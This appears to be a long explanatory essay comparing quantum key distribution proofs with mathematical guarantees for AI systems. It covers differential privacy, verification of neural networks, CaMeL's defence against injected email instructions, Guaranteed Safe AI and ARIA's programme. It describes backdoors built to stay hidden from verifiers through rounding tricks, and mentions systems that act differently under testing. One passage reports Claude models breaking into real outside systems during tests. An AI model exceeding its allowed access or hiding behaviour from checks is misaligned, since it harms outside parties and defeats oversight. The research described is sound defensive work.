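A simple example is a survey with an embarrassing question. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer "yes" or "no" at random. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. Anyone who says "yes" can plausibly deny that it is their true answer, but the researchers can still estimate the share of true "yes" answers in a large group.

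Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular woman's record is in a dataset. If δ is zero, seeing the algorithm's output can raise the attacker's confidence to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Largest change in the probability of any output | Attacker's confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.11 | At most 52.5% |
| 1 | × 2.72 | At most 73% |
| 2 | × 7.39 | At most 88% |
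| 8 | × 2,981 | At most 99.97% |

An ε of 8 is therefore a very weak guarantee by itself, although real attacks may be much less successful than the bound allows. The epsilon of QKD corresponds more closely to δ than to this ε. When ε is zero, no event's probability can change by more than δ, and the trace distance gives the same guarantee for a key.

As in QKD, the losses add up, so ten analyses of the same data with ε = 0.5 each have a combined ε of at most 5. The guarantee is unusually strong in that it holds whatever else the attacker knows. But it doesn't prevent conclusions about a person that follow from general patterns. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker took part.

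To train a neural network with differential privacy, developers limit how much each training example can change the weights and add random noise to every update. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained this way from the start. Its guarantee, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, applies to each "record", defined as a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. The model should reveal almost nothing about a private fact that appears in only one sequence, but the guarantee provides little assurance if the fact appears in many. Developers therefore have to choose a suitable definition of a record, and the theorem doesn't prove that they have done so.

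### Guarantees around language models and agents

VaultGemma's guarantee covers how Google trained the model and does not limit what the model may tell a user to do. Other guarantees for language models also tend to cover something connected to the model rather than the model itself.

One of the competition's problem sets, safeNLP, concerns chatbots that should recognise certain questions, such as whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The designers generated paraphrases of a sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers. A verifier then had to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly, or find a counterexample. In 2026, the verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A proof doesn't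 cover the language model that produced the numbers, and it doesn't apply if a user's wording lands outside the box. The competition also includes transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but the two in its vision set have fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

Some researchers have tried to guarantee the behaviour of the software around an agent, a model that uses tools such as email on a person's behalf. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a design called CaMeL, in which one model turns the user's request into a short program without access to any untrusted text. A second model processes the untrusted text, such as incoming emails, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a stated policy. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add steps to the program,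 even if it changes the second model's output. This guarantee assumes that the software is correct and that the policies forbid the right actions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The guarantees described so far concern a system's outputs, but people usually care more about the effects of those outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs, with three components, for guarantees about those effects.

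- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its environment.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that the system always satisfies the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of that limit, if the estimate becomes reliable as the verifier uses more computing power. The AI system can be a black box if the verifier can check its outputs.

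They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate under the same conditions is probably below one in a million miles. But conditions change. For example, human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. A system might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

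The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on where the world model comes from. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from 0 to 5. At level 1, the world model is a trained black-box simulator. At level 3, human experts have fully audited it. At level 4, it has been formally proved to be a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

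"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from 0 to 7. Level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, and level 3 is a hand-written formal rule for a limited property, such as avoiding collisions. At level 7, the specification would contain everything people want in every situation. Even a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is very hard to formalise, because whether advice is harmful depends on a great many facts about the world.

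Dalrymple and colleagues include a simple calculation of how errors in the world model weaken the result. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and that the world model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. The real system then satisfies the specification with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If n is 1,000, this is only about 37% when e is one in a thousand, and 99.9% when e is one in a million. The calculation is useful only if the value of e can be justified, which takes evidence about the world rather than another proof. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

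*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the much stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, since even a superintelligent system "can't do what's provably impossible". The plan relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Checking such a proof takes little computation, even if finding it was very hard, so people wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote it.

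Special hardware would then run only code with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the same principle to drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA. They compare the hardware's guarantees to "immutable laws of physics", which resembles the early descriptions of QKD. In their proposal, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. They expect this code to be deployed instead of neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify.

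In 2023 they acknowledged that AI could not yet do all of this but expected it to improve quickly, and it has. Ben-Shahar and colleagues, for example, used language models to write most of their formal proof of BB84's security. They also found that a correct proof can be about the wrong protocol, so people still have to check the specification.

### Why ARIA changed its programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described here. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

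In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA decided to spend more on tools that those models could use to write and check specifications and proofs.

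ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives an additional reason for the change. The original plan relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false.

The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled AI development to the tools. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. To do this, AI agents would write software for critical systems, together with proofs that it is correct.

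Some evidence suggests that this can work against real attackers. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Writing the proofs has taken so much human effort that the method was hard to apply to large systems, and ARIA hopes AI will change this. ARIA's 2026 funding call also offered money to teams that would try to break the results.

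The new focus probably makes the guarantees easier to justify, because a computer program already has a fairly precise mathematical meaning, whereas a model of an energy grid has to include weather, equipment and people. But a proof still has to match the real system. Ammann writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. Anyone who receives a proof will also need good reason to believe that it is about the system they are using.

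### What each guarantee takes as given

The entries for guaranteed safe AI describe the general design, since the exact assumptions would vary from system to system.

| Taken as given about | Bound propagation | Randomized smoothing | Differential privacy | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Rounding in the deployed network doesn't change the result | The noise is Gaussian, and rounding doesn't matter | The noise has the distribution used in the proof | The deployed system computes what the verifier analysed |
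| Inputs | The real input is within ε of the one checked | The attacker changes the picture by less than R | The definition of a record matches what one person contributes | The world model includes every relevant situation |
| Surrounding software | The system runs the verified network on the intended data | The system uses the smoothed classifier, with enough samples | Nobody can see the raw data or the steps that the proof treats as hidden | The AI system can't bypass the verified controls |
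| Environment | Nothing, because the guarantee stops at the label | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing about what else the attacker knows | The world model is accurate, or its error has a known limit |
| Specification | Every input in the region should get the same label | Every picture within R should get the same label | Hiding the effect of one record gives people enough privacy | The formal rule captures what people mean by safe |

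## Have guarantees about AI systems already failed in the same way?

Yes, since 2020 researchers have published several cases in which a guarantee about an AI system was false or gave no real protection. The theorems were correct, but the guarantees relied on false assumptions about the computer's arithmetic, the software around the model, the code meant to implement the theorem, or the kinds of change an attacker might make. All the cases come from experiments, mostly on small networks, and none was an attack on real users. The researchers weren't writing about QKD, so any parallel with it is an inference.

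### Rounding errors that break a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. MIPVerify relies on a commercial solver that works with rounded numbers, and the network it checks also rounds its results.

Jia and Rinard trained one small network on MNIST digits and another on CIFAR-10. They then darkened test pictures until MIPVerify could only just prove that the label wouldn't change within a region around each picture. Somewhere in that region, the two highest scores are almost equal, so a rounding error can determine which label the network assigns.

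They tested 32 pictures from each data set with five ways of running the same network, all available in the standard software library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a picture inside the supposedly safe region that the network labeled differently. The success rate depended on how the computer did the arithmetic. With a fast but less precise method called Winograd convolution, the attack worked in 32 of 64 cases, compared with 8 to 18 of 64 for each of the other four.

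These failures matter little for ordinary pictures, because the attack needs a picture at the edge of what the verifier can prove. CROWN, which is less precise, proved that 29 of the 32 original digits were robust but couldn't prove this for any of the darkened versions, so it gave no false guarantees. To fool CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the network themselves.

An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage by exploiting the order of additions. In an example from Szász and colleagues, a computer calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision, the more accurate of the two common number formats. Double precision can't store 2⁵³ + 1, so the computer gets 0 if it works from left to right. If it subtracts first, it gets the correct answer, 1.

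In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a neuron that computes a sum of this kind. The network added the 1 last and got the right answer, but MIPVerify's solver added the terms in a different order and got 0. The neuron could therefore act as a switch that was always off in the verifier's calculation but not in the real network.

The team used this switch to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is slightly brighter than black, the network gives the next digit up, so it labels a 3 as a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST picture, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. The verifier allowed changes large enough to brighten the pixel, so it should have reported that an attacker could cause errors on 100% of the test pictures. It reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

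In that attack, the verifier itself made a rounding error. Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that a guarantee can fail even when the verifier avoids such errors by controlling its own rounding. Each of their networks is safe in exact arithmetic, and a sound verifier correctly proves this. But running the same network on a computer that adds numbers in a certain order, or with a certain precision, activates a backdoor that changes the network's behavior, without any trigger in the picture.

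Szász and colleagues proved that the usual methods of sound verification, interval analysis and its variants, don't guarantee anything about the deployed network. All the well-known verifiers they tested were vulnerable. As with the blinded detectors, the theorem was true of the model, but an attacker could choose conditions in which it no longer held for the real system.

Researchers constructed these examples in the lab, and the backdoors work only if an attacker can tamper with the network before anyone verifies it. That could happen if a company downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to decide whether to trust it.

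### Can a cautious certifier absorb the errors?

Some certifiers deliberately overestimate how much a network's output can change, which might leave enough margin to cover rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this idea on a certifier that uses formally verified code and calculates with exact fractions.

The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly the gap between two scores can shrink as the picture changes. It certifies a picture for a radius r if, for every competing label,

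m > L × r,

where m is the gap between the winning score and the competing one, and L is the Lipschitz constant for that pair. If the gap is 2 and L is 5, for example, a radius of 0.3 is safe because 5 × 0.3 is only 1.5.

Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three networks, so the margin does not make the certificates sound. But the radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, while people normally use these networks with radii between 0.141 and 0.3. At the normal radii, Murray searched around every certified test picture and found no false certificates, so rounding did not seem to be a problem in practice for these networks on these pictures.

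The result changed when Murray tampered with the weights. The altered networks add a large constant in one layer and cancel it in the next. In exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In the deployed network, the large numbers cause rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The certifier could not detect this because it does not check the network's arithmetic.

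The altered MNIST network still labelled 98.33% of test pictures correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures at the normal radius, and Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. Murray also refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. The true numbers may be higher, since the search could have missed some false certificates.

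This also shows why adding a margin without a proof is unsafe. Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a network for a radius of 0.1 and then promising only 0.09999, because the size of the error depends on the network and an attacker can make it larger. The QRate auditors' 1% rule has a similar weakness, since nobody has proved that its margin is large enough.

### Repairs for rounding

Zombori and colleagues proposed defending against their own attack by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. This doesn't affect the network's accuracy, but it stops the large numbers from cancelling exactly. About half the time, the backdoor then stays off permanently. Otherwise it still works, but the verifier can detect it, as it did for 98.3% of the pictures in their test. They expected other numerical attacks to be possible, so this defence is comparable to the patches for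 QKD detectors.

A more thorough repair is to make rounding errors impossible by using fixed-point arithmetic, which represents every number as a whole number of small steps. Sums of whole numbers are exact in any order, provided they don't become too large to store.

Jia and Rinard describe a version that can run on ordinary hardware. Every neuron's output must be a multiple of a step s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. The exact result is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computer's error is never more than E, and

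s₀s₁ > 2E,

then rounding to the nearest multiple always recovers the exact result. With a combined step of 0.01 and an error of at most 0.004, for instance, a computed value of 0.3037 can only mean 0.30. The drawback is that developers must build the network this way from the start. In 2020, Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied the training and verification of such networks much less than those of ordinary ones.

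**Bounding the error.** Murray's own repair keeps ordinary arithmetic and adds an allowance E for rounding, so the condition becomes

m > L × r + E.

Here E has to cover the rounding error at the picture and at every other picture within the radius. In the example above, an allowance of 0.6 would raise the right-hand side to 2.1, and the certifier would refuse to issue the certificate. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It certified nothing at the normal radii for the networks with altered weights.

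For normal networks, the number of certifications lost depends on the task. The table gives the share of test pictures that received a correct label and a certificate. For the last column, Murray reduced the allowance by using a more precise calculation to measure the network's errors before deployment.

| Data set | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
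| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

Other methods can lose much more. GPUPoly, another verifier that accounts for rounding, reached 90.5% on MNIST with its own single-precision analysis but at most 0.02% on four other data sets, including Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

These figures are for networks that run in single precision. In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates by allowing for rounding. But double precision takes more memory and computing time. AI hardware is moving towards less precise 16-bit and even 8-bit numbers, and Murray's method certified nothing at 16 bits.

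Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified. The theory also assumes standard rounding rules, which some specialised hardware doesn't follow, so somebody has to check both the program and the hardware.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding, instead of an idealized version. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this can reveal. The function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use, never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

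Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 short programs containing neural network code, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The team knew the right answer for each program. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and gave no answer for the rest. They also couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. The team concludes that these tools aren't ready for the task, although they have improved over the years.

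The order of additions is a particular problem. When a computer splits a sum among many processors, the number of possible orders grows exponentially, and Zombori and colleagues point out that a sound verifier would have to cover all of them. The car-parts company Continental (2026) presented slides on a verifier that handles the order of operations and can detect backdoors of this type. The work was still being prepared for publication in February 2026.

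### Software around the model

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that removing duplicates from training data can invalidate a differential privacy guarantee. Developers usually remove duplicates before training starts, partly to protect privacy, since models tend to memorise text and pictures that appear many times in the data.

The usual proof establishes the guarantee for the training data. But people want protection for all the data the developer collected, before the filter removes any records. If one person's picture causes the filter to remove many records, then two collections that differ in one record can produce training sets that differ in many.

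To demonstrate this, the team chose one CIFAR-10 picture and added 256 altered copies of it to the data. The filter treated each copy as a duplicate of the original but not of the other copies. Whether it kept the copies therefore depended on whether the original was present, so the datasets filtered with and without the original differed in 256 records. The team then trained models with differential privacy and tested how easily an attacker could tell which dataset a model was trained on.

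| Epsilon according to the usual proof | Epsilon of the whole system, as measured |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | At least 17 |
| 3 | At least 22 |

At an epsilon of 7.5, an attacker's confidence that a record is in the data can rise from 50% to 99.9%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. People had applied a proof about the filtered data to the unfiltered data. Debenedetti and colleagues stress that neither the proof nor their code contained a mistake.

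In the experiment, the attacker could add mislabelled pictures to the training data and knew which filter the developer used. Such an attacker is plausible when the data is collected from the internet, but the team ran the attack only in the laboratory, not on a deployed private model.

The same paper includes a test on a real product, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. Copilot had an optional filter that blocked output matching its training data. If Copilot could produce a passage with the filter on, the passage was probably not in the training data. The team used this to work out that GitHub had last collected the data in October 2021. The data was public, so this harmed nobody, and GitHub had not offered a mathematical guarantee.

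In a simulation of this kind of leak with other language models, the team added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the list of text that a filter should block. The models had never trained on these keys, yet the team recovered about 90% of them by observing what the filter blocked, using around 340,000 queries per key. A proof that training was private would have been correct here, but it would not have protected the keys, because they leaked through the filter. QKD has the same problem when Alice's electronics reveal a bit that her photons keep secret.

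The repair is an end-to-end privacy analysis, which covers every step from collecting the data to answering the user. For duplicates, developers would need to combine a privacy guarantee for the filter with one for training. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that this is difficult because the parts interact. They hope for new ways to remove duplicates without creating this side channel, and they don't recommend leaving duplicates in the data, since that usually causes worse leaks.

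Assumptions about an AI system's environment can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that testers assumed certain test systems were isolated when they were connected to the internet, and that Claude models broke into real outside systems. Nobody had claimed to have proved that the test systems were isolated, so this was not a failed proof.

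### Code that doesn't match its proof

A privacy guarantee can also fail because of a simple programming mistake. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) examined backpropagation clipping, a newly published method for training private models. Its reported accuracy on MNIST was 98.9% with an epsilon of 0.21. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this was 30 times better than the previous best result.

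They checked the claim with a privacy audit, which attacks the system and calculates how large epsilon must be for the attack to work so well. If an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private, every attack that tries to detect a particular record must satisfy

(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ e^ε.

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attack reports that the record is present when it is, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often it reports this when the record is absent. With an epsilon of 0.21, and ignoring the tiny δ, the TPR can be at most 1.23 times the FPR.

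The team trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled picture. The attack reported the extra picture for 4,922 of the models trained on it and for 174 of the others, a ratio of about 28. Even after a generous allowance for chance, epsilon had to be above 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value.

The cause was a coding error. During training, the program processed pictures in batches of 4,096 and was supposed to add enough random noise to hide the effect of any one picture. It divided the noise by the batch size one time too many, making the noise 4,096 times too small. The method's developers accepted the finding and were correcting the code. With the right amount of noise, the models were much less accurate, so the error also explains at least part of the impressive result.

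The team tested this research code on public pictures of digits, so no private data leaked. But this was a real claim about a real program, and the auditors had not planted the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues had also seen very similar mistakes in two other implementations of differential privacy.

Audits are a practical way to catch such mistakes. The team trained far more models than it needed to, since 1,000 would have refuted the claim with 99% confidence after about eight hours of training on one graphics processor. A test that needs even less computation compares the size of each training update with the limit that the proof assumes, and the faulty code fails it. However, an audit can only refute a guarantee, not confirm it, because a better attack might succeed where the audit's attack failed.

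Later work has tried to make audits part of ordinary software development. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) points out that most auditing tools examine only a program's inputs and outputs. This works poorly for modern systems, which chain many different components together. The paper proposes a "privacy debugger" that also examines what happens inside the program.

### True certificates for wrong labels

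A robustness certificate can be true, with correct code and arithmetic, and still mislead the people who rely on it. It covers only changes to the input within a certified radius, and people can fail to notice much larger changes, such as a slight shadow across a photograph.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, used this to create "spoofed certificates". They changed pictures by more than the certified radius, but kept the changes smooth and the colours balanced so that people would hardly notice. The changes also moved each picture well inside the region of a wrong label. The classifier then gave the wrong label, such as "hook" for a picture of a black swan, with a certificate that small changes wouldn't affect the label.

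The certificates were true, because small changes to the altered picture didn't change its label. Ghiasi and colleagues describe each certificate as "still technically correct". The mistake was to believe that a certified label is probably right, or that nobody has tampered with a certified picture.

The team attacked the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures received larger certified radii on average than natural ones. On ImageNet, this was true only at the lowest noise level, and by a small margin.

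| Data set | Noise level σ | Average radius, natural pictures | Average radius, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

A user could not reject the altered CIFAR-10 pictures by requiring a large radius, because that would exclude more of the natural pictures than of the altered ones.

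Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained for bound propagation, whose certificates covered changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. About 33% of the altered pictures got a wrong label with a certificate, while only 28–29% of natural pictures got a correct label with one.

These were laboratory attacks on published research models, and the attacker knew the network's weights. But the underlying gap is easy to exploit because it doesn't depend on rare rounding errors or a tampered network. The attacks resemble laser seeding in QKD, which exploits a property of the light that BB84 doesn't check.

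*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) also points out that certificates can't distinguish clean pictures from altered ones, and adds that certificates can help an attacker. A certificate shows how much a picture must be altered before its label can change, so an attacker doesn't need to try smaller changes. An attack that used this information found the smallest successful changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its typical change was more than 10% smaller.

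Better arithmetic or code can't fix this problem, because the calculation is already correct. Developers could certify a wider property that also covers shadows, colour shifts or rotations. But they would have to describe each kind of change mathematically, and an attacker could look for one they had left out.

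## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The failures of guarantees for AI systems look much like the attacks on QKD, but we can't tell from a handful of laboratory cases how far the similarity extends. QKD systems use lasers and detectors for one narrow task, whereas AI systems are software that people use for almost anything. Experience in two other fields helps show which lessons transfer. Cryptographers have relied on security proofs for ordinary encryption since the 1970s, and programmers have proved substantial programs correct and then let other people try to break them.

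### Proofs in ordinary cryptography

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser applied the history of failed security proofs to AI in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. The institute was studying how to build "friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people.

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking a certain encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. Cryptographers came to call such systems "provably secure", and MIRI gives three reasons why the phrase misleads. First, nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Second, the proof may leave out something the attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who could trick a user into decrypting a chosen message would find Rabin's system much easier to break. Third, the proof may be wrong, like the four-page proof of a signature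 scheme's security that one team published in 2007 and another refuted in 2009.

MIRI concludes that AI can't be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because the formal definition of friendliness and the proof could both contain mistakes. It expects friendliness to be much harder to define correctly than security, because the definition involves a good deal of philosophy. It still wants proofs because it thinks a system proved correct might work and an unproved one definitely won't. QKD supports only the first of these claims, since the attacks on it don't show how systems designed without proofs would have fared.

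Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, describe a failure in Bluetooth. When two devices pair, each picks a secret number and sends the other a point on a curve, which has an x and a y coordinate. Each device multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number, and both arrive at the same key. To detect tampering, both then display six digits computed from the data they exchanged, and the owner checks that the digits match.

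Lindell proved this procedure secure in 2009. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann found an attack that worked on every implementation of Bluetooth. The six digits depended only on the x coordinates, so someone between the devices could set both y coordinates to zero without changing the digits. Multiplying such a point by an even number gives a fixed result, which many devices store as zero. A quarter of the time, both secret numbers are even, and the attacker then knows the key. In the version Lindell analysed, the digits depended on both coordinates, so they would have exposed the change.

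The real procedure differed from the one in the proof by a detail that can be stated in one sentence, yet an attack took nine years to appear. Imperfect hardware played no part in this mismatch, so proofs about the wrong system also occur outside quantum optics. That makes them a more serious concern for AI.

Koblitz and Menezes want cryptographers to keep using proofs. Writing a proof forces cryptographers to be precise, and the proof rules out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others. Attackers can also read a published proof and skip the attacks it rules out.

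### The record of verified software

Formally verified software comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification. It is the closest precedent for guarantees about AI, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now plans to have AI write a lot of it. The proof always relies on some parts that are trusted to work correctly, which programmers call the trusted computing base. For the device drivers in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), these parts include the program that checks the proofs, the processor, and the tool that joins the verified code to other code.

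CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. Its proof shows that if the translation succeeds, and the program does nothing that C leaves undefined, the instructions have the same observable behaviour as the program.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for disagreements. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, produced wrong code without warning at some point.

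Six of the errors found in CompCert were in a part of the compiler that its proof didn't cover. Two more came from its model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number, though the next program in the chain caught the mistake. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code, which wasn't true of any other compiler they tested.

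CompCert's advantage later shrank, at least on this kind of test. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran another million random programs through CompCert 2.1, GCC and Clang (LLVM's C compiler) and found no errors in any of them. Years of testing and fixing had apparently made the unverified compilers almost as reliable as the verified one. But only CompCert has a proof that also covers programs nobody has tried.

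A distributed system keeps several servers in agreement even when some of them crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified research prototypes of such systems.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The code assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, so a partial one crashed the server |
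| Specification | 2 | The team switched off the handling of duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proof-finding program crashed, another tool reported that the software was correct |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The team spent more than eight months on the search and looked for mistakes in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems. Those systems were larger and had far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have worked where they applied.

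QKD's failures also occurred at the boundary between what the theorem covers and what it assumes. But that boundary was much easier to examine in these software systems, where it consisted of a few hundred lines of code that anyone could read. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

**Cryptographic libraries.** A dispute in 2026 suggests that these problems also affect software in everyday use. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries advertised as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The *Cryspen Series* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, adds three bugs in the verified code, two of them in the specification. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) finds that the tool for translating the source code into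 the proof language can change the code's meaning. When that happens, the proof is about a slightly different program, as in the Bluetooth case.

Cryspen, the company behind both libraries, defends its methods in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which describes an older library, HACL*. That library has 245,000 lines of verified source code and has had "several bugs" in nine years of use. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, but they agree that a user needs to know where the verified part ends.

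The most encouraging case is HACMS, the US military programme that Ammann cites in support of ARIA's new plan. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that when the programme began, professional attackers easily took remote control of a small drone and an uncrewed version of a Boeing helicopter. Researchers and Boeing engineers then rebuilt the critical software, and the attackers tried again at the end of each of three 18-month phases. They had the source code and documents and had attended design meetings, but they never disrupted the rebuilt vehicles.

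The new design depended on seL4, a verified operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code that keeps programs separate from each other. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, explain that the engineers didn't try to verify the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux and probably had flaws. The engineers put it in its own compartment and assumed that an attacker controlled it. Even when given full control of that compartment, the attackers couldn't get out of it. In a February 2017 flight with a safety pilot on board, the helicopter stayed on course while hostile camera software attacked its mission computer.

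The guarantee had limits. The proofs didn't cover secrets that leak through timing, the analysis left out radio jamming, and Klein and colleagues say the link between the kernel's theorems and the security of the whole vehicle remained informal. Even so, a determined adversary with inside knowledge failed repeatedly against a real system, and few of the QKD systems in the published experiments held up as well.

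### Can a model be sound without being exact?

Verifying software mostly requires a model of a computer. The guaranteed safe AI design also requires a model of the world, and its critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough one.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Hatfield-Dodds, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He especially criticizes Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove each sequence safe, since biologists don't know what much of human genetic material does. He still supports formal verification as one method among several.

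Nora Ammann answers this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One critic quoted there points out that engineers verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing itself. Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, and that no model is perfect. But the model doesn't have to be exact if it is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows for everything the real system might do and perhaps much that it never will.

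Let R be the set of things that can really happen, M the set that the model allows, and S the set that the specification accepts as safe. If

R ⊆ M and M ⊆ S,

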